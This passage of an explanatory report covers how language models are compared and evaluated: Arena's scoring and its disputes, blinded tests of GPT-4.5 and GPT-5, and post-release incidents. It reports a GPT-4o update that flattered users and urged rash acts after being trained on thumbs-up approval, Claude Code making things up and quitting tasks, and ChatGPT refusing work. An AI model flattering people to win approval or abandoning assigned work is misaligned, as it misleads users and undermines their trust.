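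Length and formatting also affect how useful a reply is. If a new version uses too many headings, testers won't see that fault in a comparison that forbids headings. An instruction to be brief can remove an explanation that a beginner needs. A company can run the comparison twice, once with ordinary replies and once with short, plain ones. If the new version wins only with ordinary replies, its advantage is probably in presentation, or in detail that the short replies had no room for. If it wins both, presentation is unlikely to be the whole reason.

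### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has run the largest public blinded comparison since 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names.

No visitor compares every model with every other, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength, β. The probability that model A beats model B is

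1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Arena reports them on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The method also estimates the odds for pairs that nobody has compared. If A's odds of beating B are two to one, and B's odds of beating C are also two to one, it estimates A's odds of beating C at four to one.

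Long, heavily formatted replies can win votes regardless of their content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore added measures of style to the same equation. They measured the difference in length as a share of the two replies' total length, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as a difference of 0.02, and 20 against 40 as 0.33. They measured differences in headings, bold type and lists in a similar way. The adjusted score estimates how a model would do if its replies matched its opponents' on these features.

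Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But a reply may be longer because it includes reasoning that makes it better, and the adjustment would then unfairly lower the model's score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say randomised trials would be needed to separate length from quality. The adjustment also comes after the vote, so it can't stop a voter from recognising a model.

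### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a ranking can be unfair even when the voting is fair. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They found that companies could test many unreleased variants under code names and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

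To show how this helps, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but a company can still gain from the noise by keeping the higher score. With intervals this wide, the average gain would be about 6 points from submitting two identical copies and 22 points from submitting 27 copies. A model with a 22-point lead wins only 53% of the time, which few users would notice, but that lead could move it up several places in the ranking.

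The two sides disagreed more about real variants, which differ in quality. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although in their summary of findings they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

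Arena is right that new votes will remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, for the same reason that testers should check a suspicion in new conversations. But new votes won't remove the advantage of having picked the variant that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, though that is true only to the extent that Arena's voters want what the model's users want.

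Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, which companies can use to train their models. In their experiment, training on more Arena data raised a small model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

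Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until it collects enough votes after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Companies can still test several variants and keep the results private, which Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to forbid.

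### What blinding can't correct

Blinding does not make up for a small sample or a narrow set of prompts. Detecting a 60% preference takes 194 pairs whether or not the testers know the models' names.

The prompts may also differ from what a company's own users ask. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that about 26% of prompts involved coding and 12% creative writing. A company whose users mostly want advice about their families would learn little from the overall score, even if people voted honestly.

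A tester who enjoys praise will choose the more flattering reply even when they don't know which model wrote it. Arena has extended its style adjustment to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of a reply, which may correct for some of this bias. Surge AI's evaluators rated sycophancy separately from their overall preference, so a company using that design can see whether the preferred model is also the more sycophantic one.

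Voters can also prefer a reply that is wrong. Surge AI says it examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that expert evaluators do better, and even professionals often disagree about the same work, so the figure doesn't show that half the votes were mistakes. Still, voters can't reliably judge facts they are unable to check. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions in real sessions where models carry out tasks.

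### Blinding whole conversations

Comparing single replies can't reveal behaviour that develops over a long conversation, such as gradually giving in to a user's false belief. In the 2025 data, about 18% of Arena's prompts were part of a longer conversation, and about 70% of votes were the first in their session.

When a visitor continues after voting, Arena chooses two new models and gives both of them the winning reply as context, so they may be continuing a conversation that neither of them wrote. Arena found that Gemini models did worse in later rounds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The drop for Gemini models was smaller when the previous winning reply also came from a Gemini model. In 2026 Arena found that models had an advantage when earlier replies came from the same organisation, and began correcting for it.

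A tester can instead send every message to both models and let each build on its own earlier replies. But the conversations soon diverge, and a follow-up question that suits one may make no sense in the other. The tester can also hold two separate conversations, with the models under code names and in random order, using the same opening message and goal. Each conversation is then natural, but the tester has to compare the second with a memory of the first. In either design, testers must agree not to ask the models who made them.

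Long conversations also give testers more clues to a model's identity, and they take far more time. Surge AI's evaluators spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or about 53 minutes each, including the ratings and written reasons. At that pace, 194 comparisons would take 171 hours, more than four working weeks for one person. A company could use single replies for the broad comparison and whole conversations only for behaviours it suspects build up over time. For example, if the new version seems to give in to pressure, testers could state the same false belief to both versions and record the turn at which each first agrees.

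## What blinded comparisons of released models have found

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had access to GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release in February 2025. He thought everything about it was a little better than before, and invited the public to check part of that judgement in a blinded vote. Voters preferred an older model's reply on four of his five prompts. Six months later, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and two blinded comparisons found people almost evenly divided between the two models.

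### Karpathy's five polls

In his announcement of the vote, reprinted in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, Karpathy recalled that GPT-4 had been about 20% better than GPT-3.5 at everything, though few prompts clearly showed the difference. He began testing GPT-4.5 "with that expectation". GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), so he concentrated on things like humour, creativity and general understanding.

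He chose five amusing prompts, posted one reply from each model for each, and asked people on the social network X to vote for the better reply. He planned to reveal the models' names after eight hours. Investing.com's *GPT-4.5: Next big leap or overpriced mess?* (2025) gives the results.

| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 makes fun of GPT-4, which answers back | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
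| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

Karpathy called the older model "GPT4", and Investing.com repeats the name, but it was very probably GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, and the blog post *GPT4.5: A Complete Review and How It Compares To Others* both identify it as GPT-4o. Losing to GPT-4o reflects less badly on the newer model than losing to the original GPT-4 of 2023 would, because OpenAI did a lot of work on its models between the two releases.

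According to TBPN Digest's *gpt 45 reviewed 10x more compute but is the improvement worth it* (2025), Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5 in all five cases. He attributed his disagreement with the voters to "high taste", meaning that he noticed a punchier insult or a cleverer rhyme scheme that casual readers missed. But unlike the voters, he knew which model had written each reply, and the polls can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of his taste. A colleague could have tested this easily by shuffling the ten replies before Karpathy first read them. If he had still chosen GPT-4.5 all five times, luck would have been an unlikely explanation, since someone with no preference would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing so.

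Karpathy soon came to doubt his own method. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On GPT-4.5*, he wrote that AI had an evaluation crisis and that he no longer knew which metrics to look at. He had turned to vibe checks instead, but feared they were misleading, with "too much opportunity for confirmation bias, too low sample size". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Both worries apply to his test of GPT-4.5, in which he expected a small improvement in everything and then reported one.

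### Many votes on five prompts

If 1,000 people voted in each poll, the margin of error on a 36% share would be about three percentage points, so it would be clear that voters preferred the older model's to-do list for a black hole. But that poll compared only one list from each model. GPT-4.5 might have written a funnier list on another attempt, or done better with a different prompt. More voters would make each of the five results more precise, but the sample size for judging which model writes better comedy would still be five prompts.

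If the two models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any poll. Five polls could then turn out in 32 equally likely ways, and in 12 of them one model wins at least four. The two-sided p-value for a 4 to 1 result is therefore 12/32, or 0.375. Even a 5 to 0 result would have given a p-value of 0.0625, so no outcome of these polls could have met the usual 5% threshold. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of such polls that GPT-4.5 would win runs from about 4% to 62%.

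This treats the prompts as a random sample, but Karpathy chose them himself. If he chose ones where he had particularly liked GPT-4.5's replies, the selection favoured GPT-4.5, which makes its poor result more surprising. All five prompts also asked for something playful, whereas GPT-4.5's clearest measured gain was in knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 62.5%, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Box, a company that stores businesses' documents, reported that its accuracy at extracting fields from legal contracts was also 19 percentage points higher. Karpathy's broader impression that the model had improved may therefore have been right even if the model was no funnier.

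### OpenAI's own testers

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), by contrast, reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries, depending on the type. Nathan Labenz, an AI commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the highest figure is for professional queries and warns against underestimating it, since the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only about 70% of the time. On Arena's scale, 63.2% is a lead of roughly 94 points and 57.0% a lead of 49.

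OpenAI doesn't say how many queries the testers judged or whether they knew which model was which. With fewer than about 200 queries of a given type, a figure as low as 57% would not differ significantly from an even split. If the testers knew the models' names, that could explain the seven-point advantage, since labels alone produced one of about that size in the experiment on literary style. Mowshowitz also wanted to see the results with an "about the same" option, because a narrow win can include many pairs between which people had little preference.

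If OpenAI's figures are sound, GPT-4.5's results in Karpathy's five polls were unlucky but not remarkable. With a 60% chance of winning each poll, it would win at most one of the five about 9% of the time (0.4^5 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4). With a 57% chance per poll, it would do so about 11% of the time.

The calculation assumes, as a simplification, that a preference on 60% of queries means a 60% chance of winning a poll. This holds only if everyone would choose the same reply to any given prompt. At the other extreme, if each voter had an independent 60% chance of preferring GPT-4.5 whatever the prompt, GPT-4.5 would win nearly every large poll with about 60% of the vote, and shares of 35% would be practically impossible. Real preferences are probably somewhere in between, with broad agreement about some replies and a split over others.

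Counting wins also leaves out the size of each win. GPT-4.5's average share over the five polls was 41%, with a standard deviation of nine points between prompts. The standard error is about four points, and with only five values the 95% interval is fairly wide, from 30% to 52%. That includes an even split but not 57%. If Karpathy's prompts had been a random sample of OpenAI's, and his voters had shared the tastes of OpenAI's testers, results this far apart would be surprising. It is more likely that the two comparisons used different kinds of prompt and different kinds of judge, though an average of five numbers is weak evidence even for that.

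A tester who compared these models for an afternoon could easily have agreed with Karpathy's voters. If people prefer the new model in 57% of pairs, a tester who reads 20 pairs still has about a one-in-three chance of preferring it in no more than half of them.

### Whether the voters lacked taste

Some people blamed the voters. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, said that ranking models by their writing requires recognising good writing, which many people can't do. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems stark and obvious, and mentioned research in which people preferred GPT-4's poetry to that of great human poets.

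Qureshi's last point is serious. If readers with little interest in poetry choose an AI's verses over a great poet's, a public vote on poems doesn't measure literary quality. Experts in other fields also see faults that novices miss, as people trained in entomology did when they reviewed an AI system's insect labels. Karpathy may well have noticed real improvements that most voters missed.

Mowshowitz's own votes count at least a little against this explanation. He is an experienced user who has repeatedly praised GPT-4.5's taste. Yet when he voted without seeing the models' names or trying to work out which was which, he preferred the older model's reply in three of the five pairs. In those three he thought both replies were bad and picked the one that was "modestly less awful". He also asked Claude to guess which model wrote each reply and which reply was better, and its answers seemed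 more or less random. One person's votes on five pairs hardly prove that taste played no part.

Some other testers who, like Karpathy, knew which model was which also disagreed with him. Raj Dandeker of Vizuara Labs tried the models on mathematics, teaching and emotional questions, and concluded that GPT-4.5 was only marginally better or no better. It failed his basic multiplication test, which the older model passed. He mostly tested reasoning, which Karpathy had said the new model would not advance, so both men may have described accurately what they saw.

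Mowshowitz also points out that appealing to taste can become circular. If good taste means preferring GPT-4.5, nobody with good taste can find it disappointing. To test the claim, people who say they can see the difference could choose the better output in each of 20 new pairs, with the model names hidden. Someone who picked GPT-4.5 at least 15 times would be unlikely to have done so by luck, since a person with no preference would do so only about 2% of the time. If several such people chose independently and mostly agreed, and professional writers agreed with them, the claim that voters had missed something would be much stronger.

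One reply to Karpathy suggested another possible explanation. Heavy users can recognise when a new model does something other models don't, and many of them are impressed by the novelty. A casual reader cares whether a joke is funny and has no reason to care that it is unlike earlier models' jokes. This would make experienced testers good at noticing changes but rather too ready to consider them improvements.

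### GPT-5 and the anonymous voting site

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed its older models from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option about a day later. These users knew which model they were using, and some were angry at losing the old one, so their complaints could have come from differences between the models, the way OpenAI made the switch, or both.

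Someone posting on X as @flowersslop then built a website where visitors compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o without knowing which had written each reply. The site instructed both models to keep their replies short and unformatted, and it used the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first. Visitors chose to judge 5, 10 or 20 pairs of replies, on subjects from creative writing to technical problems, and then learned which model they had preferred. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

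Most individual results from such a site are weak evidence even of that person's own preference. A visitor with no preference who judges five pairs has a 37.5% chance of choosing the same model at least four times, just as in Karpathy's polls. With ten pairs, the chance of choosing the same model at least seven times is 34%. Many visitors whose results favored one model probably had little or no general preference.

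Pooling the results would help if everyone's were available, but people decided whether to post theirs. Someone who had complained bitterly about GPT-5 and then chose it in the blind test might post the result because it made a good story, or keep quiet out of embarrassment, and it isn't obvious which would be more common. A small majority for one model among posted results is therefore compatible with a small majority for either model among all visitors.

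### Surge AI's 850 conversations

Surge AI ran the better study, in which 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations. It used only prompts that would bring out a model's personality, such as venting or casual conversation, and kept each model's usual formatting. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties. Surge AI reports two versions of its rating scale, one with "about the same" in the middle and one without a plain tie. The 9% may therefore include conversations in which evaluators were unsure or thought one model negligibly better.

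Surge AI says partway through its article that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o, but says in the conclusion that they showed "a clear preference" for it. The first description is better. Of 850 conversations, 48% is 408 and 43% is about 366, a gap of 42. A simple sign test leaves out the ties and estimates how often two equally popular models would produce a gap at least this large. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the 774 decided conversations, or 27.8. This gives z = 1.5, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, and a p-value of about 0.13. Rounding in Surge AI's percentages could raise z to only about 1.8.

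GPT-4o won 52.7% of the decided conversations, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 56%. The real uncertainty is probably a bit larger, because evaluators held an average of 1.7 conversations each and one person's tastes carry over from one conversation to the next. A study would need about 2,600 decided conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference this small with the same simple test. A test that also used the strength of each preference, which Surge AI recorded, might be more sensitive.

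Surge AI paid for this study itself and no AI company took part, so Surge had no obvious reason to favor either model. But it sells human evaluations, so it had a reason to want them to look revealing, and a "clear preference" promotes them better than a result that chance could explain.

The study did find clear differences in particular qualities. Evaluators flagged GPT-4o for sycophancy in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 2%. With 850 conversations, that is roughly 77 cases against 17, a gap of about six standard errors. The difference would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 13 labels that evaluators applied to each model. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of sycophantic replies also fell sharply, from 14.5% to under 6%. These rates differ from the study's, as one would expect with different prompts and definitions.

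So a tester who reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 flattered people less would have been right, but would have gone well beyond this evidence by adding that most people would like it less. Surge AI's evaluators often noticed the same qualities but valued them differently. One found that GPT-5 satisfied a need for logic but missed the vulnerability in the prompt, while GPT-4o felt like a friend. Another, who wanted practical dating advice, marked GPT-4o down for offering only validation.

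### Why the two results can differ

Voters on the site preferred GPT-5 and participants in the Surge AI study preferred GPT-4o, but both margins were small enough that the disagreement may be due to chance. If people were evenly divided, two comparisons would favor different models half the time. Differences in design could also have produced a real disagreement.

The most obvious difference between the two comparisons was their prompts. Surge AI left out science and advanced reasoning, and asked about the kind of conversation in which GPT-4o's warmth would be most welcome. The site included technical problems, where VentureBeat found that developers tended to prefer GPT-5's directness. Each model may have done better on the prompts that suited it.

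The site also removed much of what people had complained about. One Reddit user was upset to get a single sentence from GPT-5 where an older model would have written a little paragraph with an exclamation mark. That contrast largely disappears if both models are told to be brief. VentureBeat fairly describes the site's purpose as isolating the models' baseline language abilities, but a preference for GPT-5 under those conditions doesn't show that the Reddit user was wrong about the product. Surge AI's evaluators saw replies at their natural length, emojis included, so anyone who knew GPT-4o's style could probably guess which model was which.

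The judges also differed. Surge AI paid and vetted its evaluators, who wrote their own prompts. The site's visitors came from social media, where people were arguing about GPT-5, and judged replies to prompts someone else had written. People who ask about their own problems may value sympathy more than people who read a reply to a stranger.

A near-even split could mean that hardly anyone cared which model they got, or that about half of people strongly preferred one and half the other. Only 9% of Surge AI's comparisons were ties, so evaluators usually had at least a slight preference. Surge AI would need many conversations from each evaluator to find out whether individuals consistently preferred one model or their choices varied between conversations. If the same people kept choosing GPT-4o, then removing it from ChatGPT would have disappointed a large group of users, even though the average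 preference was close to zero.

Neither comparison could measure the loss some users described. VentureBeat cites reports that people had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion or a therapist, but an evaluator using "Model A" for the first time has no history with it to miss. Measuring this loss would take a trial lasting weeks, in which people used each model under a code name for their ordinary conversations and then said which one they wanted to keep.

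## Incidents in which impressions were later checked

Sometimes a company learns after a release whether people's impressions of a model were right, because it withdraws the model or its engineers trace a fault. This happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, Claude in late summer 2025, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in spring 2026. People who said something was wrong were at least partly right in all three cases, but only the GPT-4o case involved testers judging a model before its release. In the other two, users made the complaints, and Anthropic's own staff had mostly missed the faults.

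### OpenAI's release of the April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model in training for the kind of reply users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these remarks alone, and chose to release it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed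 the model's hidden instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers were right that something was wrong, but they didn't identify it as sycophancy, even though OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some were more worried about tone and style, and may have been noticing the same fault, since flattery is partly a matter of tone. But a colleague who heard only that the tone was odd would have had little reason to check whether the model encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's release process also had no sycophancy test that could have measured what the testers had vaguely noticed.

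Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees. It has described the release as "the wrong call" and promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B tests look good.

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to get them. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would get many thumbs-up ratings too, so a good result was little evidence that the model didn't flatter them.

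The testers deserved more attention, but that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers it had, how many of them thought the model felt off, or whether they had said the same about earlier updates that caused no trouble. If a tester says every update feels slightly off, that tester's remark is no reason to stop this one.

### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report worse replies from Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, after complaints grew more frequent and persisted, and found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

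| Bug | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | From 5 August, with fixes from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | From late August, with fixes on 4 and 12 September |

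The routing bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

If each request had been routed independently, a tester who sent 20 in early August would have had a 15% chance of encountering the bug, compared with 97% in the worst hour. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. If all 20 requests went to the same server, the tester would have had only a 0.8% chance of encountering the bug, and any tester who did would have encountered it on every request. Some users therefore had a run of bad replies while most noticed nothing, and Anthropic received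 contradictory reports from people who were all describing their own experience accurately.

A bug this rare is also hard to detect in overall figures. If 5% of replies were poor anyway and every misrouted request got a poor reply, the overall rate of poor replies would rise only to 5.76%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 13,800 conversations before the change and as many after it.

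Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and finishes the task. The bug in token selection was particularly hard to detect because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to problem conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic credits users with helping to isolate the bugs by reporting specific changes and sending examples. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English reply gives an engineer something to look for, unlike a general complaint that "Claude has got dumber".

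### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 also had three causes, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The software around the models had changed, but not the models themselves.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
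| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic again had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic they affected.

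Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it considered the change worthwhile. Users who complained had correctly noticed a difference the company already knew about. They disagreed with Anthropic about whether the difference mattered, and Anthropic eventually accepted their view.

The change to idle sessions was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again on every later turn. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug.

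Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic now wants more staff to use the exact version customers have.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, are common for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 open as he wrote. A tester who opened a new session for every trial could have tested for a month without seeing the fault.

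The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing and Anthropic's chosen evaluations had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

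Nobody could reliably notice a 3% drop from conversation. If it means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks, detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,760 separate tasks with each set of instructions, or fewer if both sets were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it tried or give a margin of error, so part of the drop may be due to chance. Reverting the instruction was sensible anyway, because it had little downside.

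Measurements from outside the company conflicted. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a blog post, notes that an independent daily benchmark of Claude Code still read "Nominal" around the time of the complaints, but argues that such benchmarks miss small losses in long sessions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports a claim by Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Without details of his method, it is hard to tell whether his team's work exposed the faults unusually well or the measure exaggerated them.

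### Stella Laurenzo's 6,852 session logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, told Anthropic that her team had noticed a decline in Claude starting in February and had then "data mined months of logs to understand why", as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports. Every senior engineer on the team had described similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

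Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. The analysis covered 6,852 of these files, which contained 234,760 actions such as reading or editing a file. Her collaborator Ben Vanik did the analysis, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). Claude wrote the resulting report, which Vanik posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

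| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts are much better than saying that Claude had become careless, because other users can repeat them on their own logs. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, but finding their cause is harder.

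The timing only partly fits Anthropic's account. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, over two weeks before the first of the three changes. Anthropic's article confirms that Claude Code got worse in March and April, but doesn't explain most of the decline in the logs. One possible cause is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in early February that lets the model decide how long to reason. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, examined another user's sessions and wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. Some users reported better results after switching the feature off, but at least one did not.

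The team's work had also changed. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March they ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and some of that work may have needed less reading. The blog post *Harness regressions are not model regressions*, from timetobuildbob, shows how misleading such a change can be. The developer's monitoring system raised an alert after Anthropic had fixed Claude Code, because the average grade for sessions with one model had dropped from 0.562 to 0.489. The drop was more than six standard errors, but it came from a change in the mix of tasks, which included more short monitoring jobs than before. Comparing similar tasks from February and March would show how much of the change in Laurenzo's logs also came from a different mix of tasks.

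The most quoted count, which is also the weakest, comes from a script Vanik wrote to stop the model from quitting when it used phrases like "should I continue?" The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but it couldn't have fired before he wrote it, and he added each phrase in response to a specific incident. A fair comparison would search the older logs for the same phrases. The total is also doubtful, because the report's five categories of phrase add up to 149, while its daily counts add up to 176 even though they cover only some of the projects.

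Some of the other figures measure the user's behaviour rather than the model's. Signs of frustration appeared in 5.8% of prompts before 8 March and 9.8% afterwards, and the word "please" became about half as common. Someone who believes that a model has got worse may be ruder to it and interrupt it more often, even if it hasn't.

Cherny objected to a different part of the analysis, which had linked the decline to the disappearance of the model's reasoning from the saved files. He replied that Anthropic had only stopped displaying the reasoning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). If so, the missing text isn't evidence that the model reasoned less. His objection doesn't affect the counts of files read, because the logs record file reads whether or not the reasoning is displayed.

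### Whether GPT-4 got lazy for the winter

Some popular complaints have ended without a confirmed cause. In late 2023, many users said that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to complete tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, said any change was unintentional and promised to look into it. Some people suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

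Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo's replies vary in length with the month it is given. He collected 477 replies to the same programming task with hidden instructions stating that the month was May, and another 477 with instructions stating that it was December. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test, the standard test for comparing two averages, gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

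Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths didn't follow a bell curve. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. His objection to the t-test isn't very convincing alone, because averages of 477 replies will usually follow a bell curve closely enough even if the individual lengths don't. His failure to reproduce the result, reported in SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, is more serious. Another attempt, described in BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, also found no significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.089.

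Lynch's p-value implies a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If that was the true effect, a repeat with about 140 replies for each month would have had an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller repeat could easily have missed it, so the failed repeats are evidence against the claim, but not conclusive.

Even a successful replication would have explained little of what users had noticed. Lynch used one prompt, so his 954 replies provide almost no evidence about other tasks. Arawjo also pointed out that the difference was too small for users to notice, and a 5% shorter reply is very different from a refusal to do the work. The test compared two stated dates, not two versions of ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether the model had changed since the autumn. According to CIO Dive, James Zou, one of the researchers behind the prime-number test of GPT-4, connected the complaints with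 the changes his team had measured that summer. The winter explanation remains unconfirmed, but users may have been right that ChatGPT had become lazier, even if the time of year wasn't the cause.

### Why these cases don't give a success rate

To judge how seriously to take a tester's warning, a company needs to know the share of faulty releases the tester flags (the hit rate) and the share of sound releases the tester flags (the false-alarm rate). Published accounts of incidents don't give either rate.

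Because the April update failed, OpenAI told the public that some testers had thought it felt off. If it had gone well, their remarks would probably have stayed inside the company, along with any similar remarks about other updates. The record also leaves out testers' clearest successes, when they find a fault and the company fixes it before release, because no incident follows.

The same problem affects users' complaints. *The Claude Code Nerf* counts five waves of accusations against Anthropic in eight months and says there was a real bug every time, but it doesn't count the complaints that faded away. It also says that in November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described complaints that Claude had got dumber as constant, and said the models mostly didn't change. If people are always complaining, some will be complaining when a real bug appears, and they will seem to have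 detected it. A rise in complaints is therefore better evidence of a bug than the existence of complaints, and a rise led Anthropic to investigate in August 2025.

The published cases show that people inside the companies can miss problems. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem but didn't identify it. At Anthropic, engineers' spot checks didn't catch the 2025 bugs, and weeks of internal testing didn't reveal that the instruction to write less had made the code worse. These cases are too few and too unusually chosen to estimate how often testers' impressions are right.

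### What one flag or three would be worth

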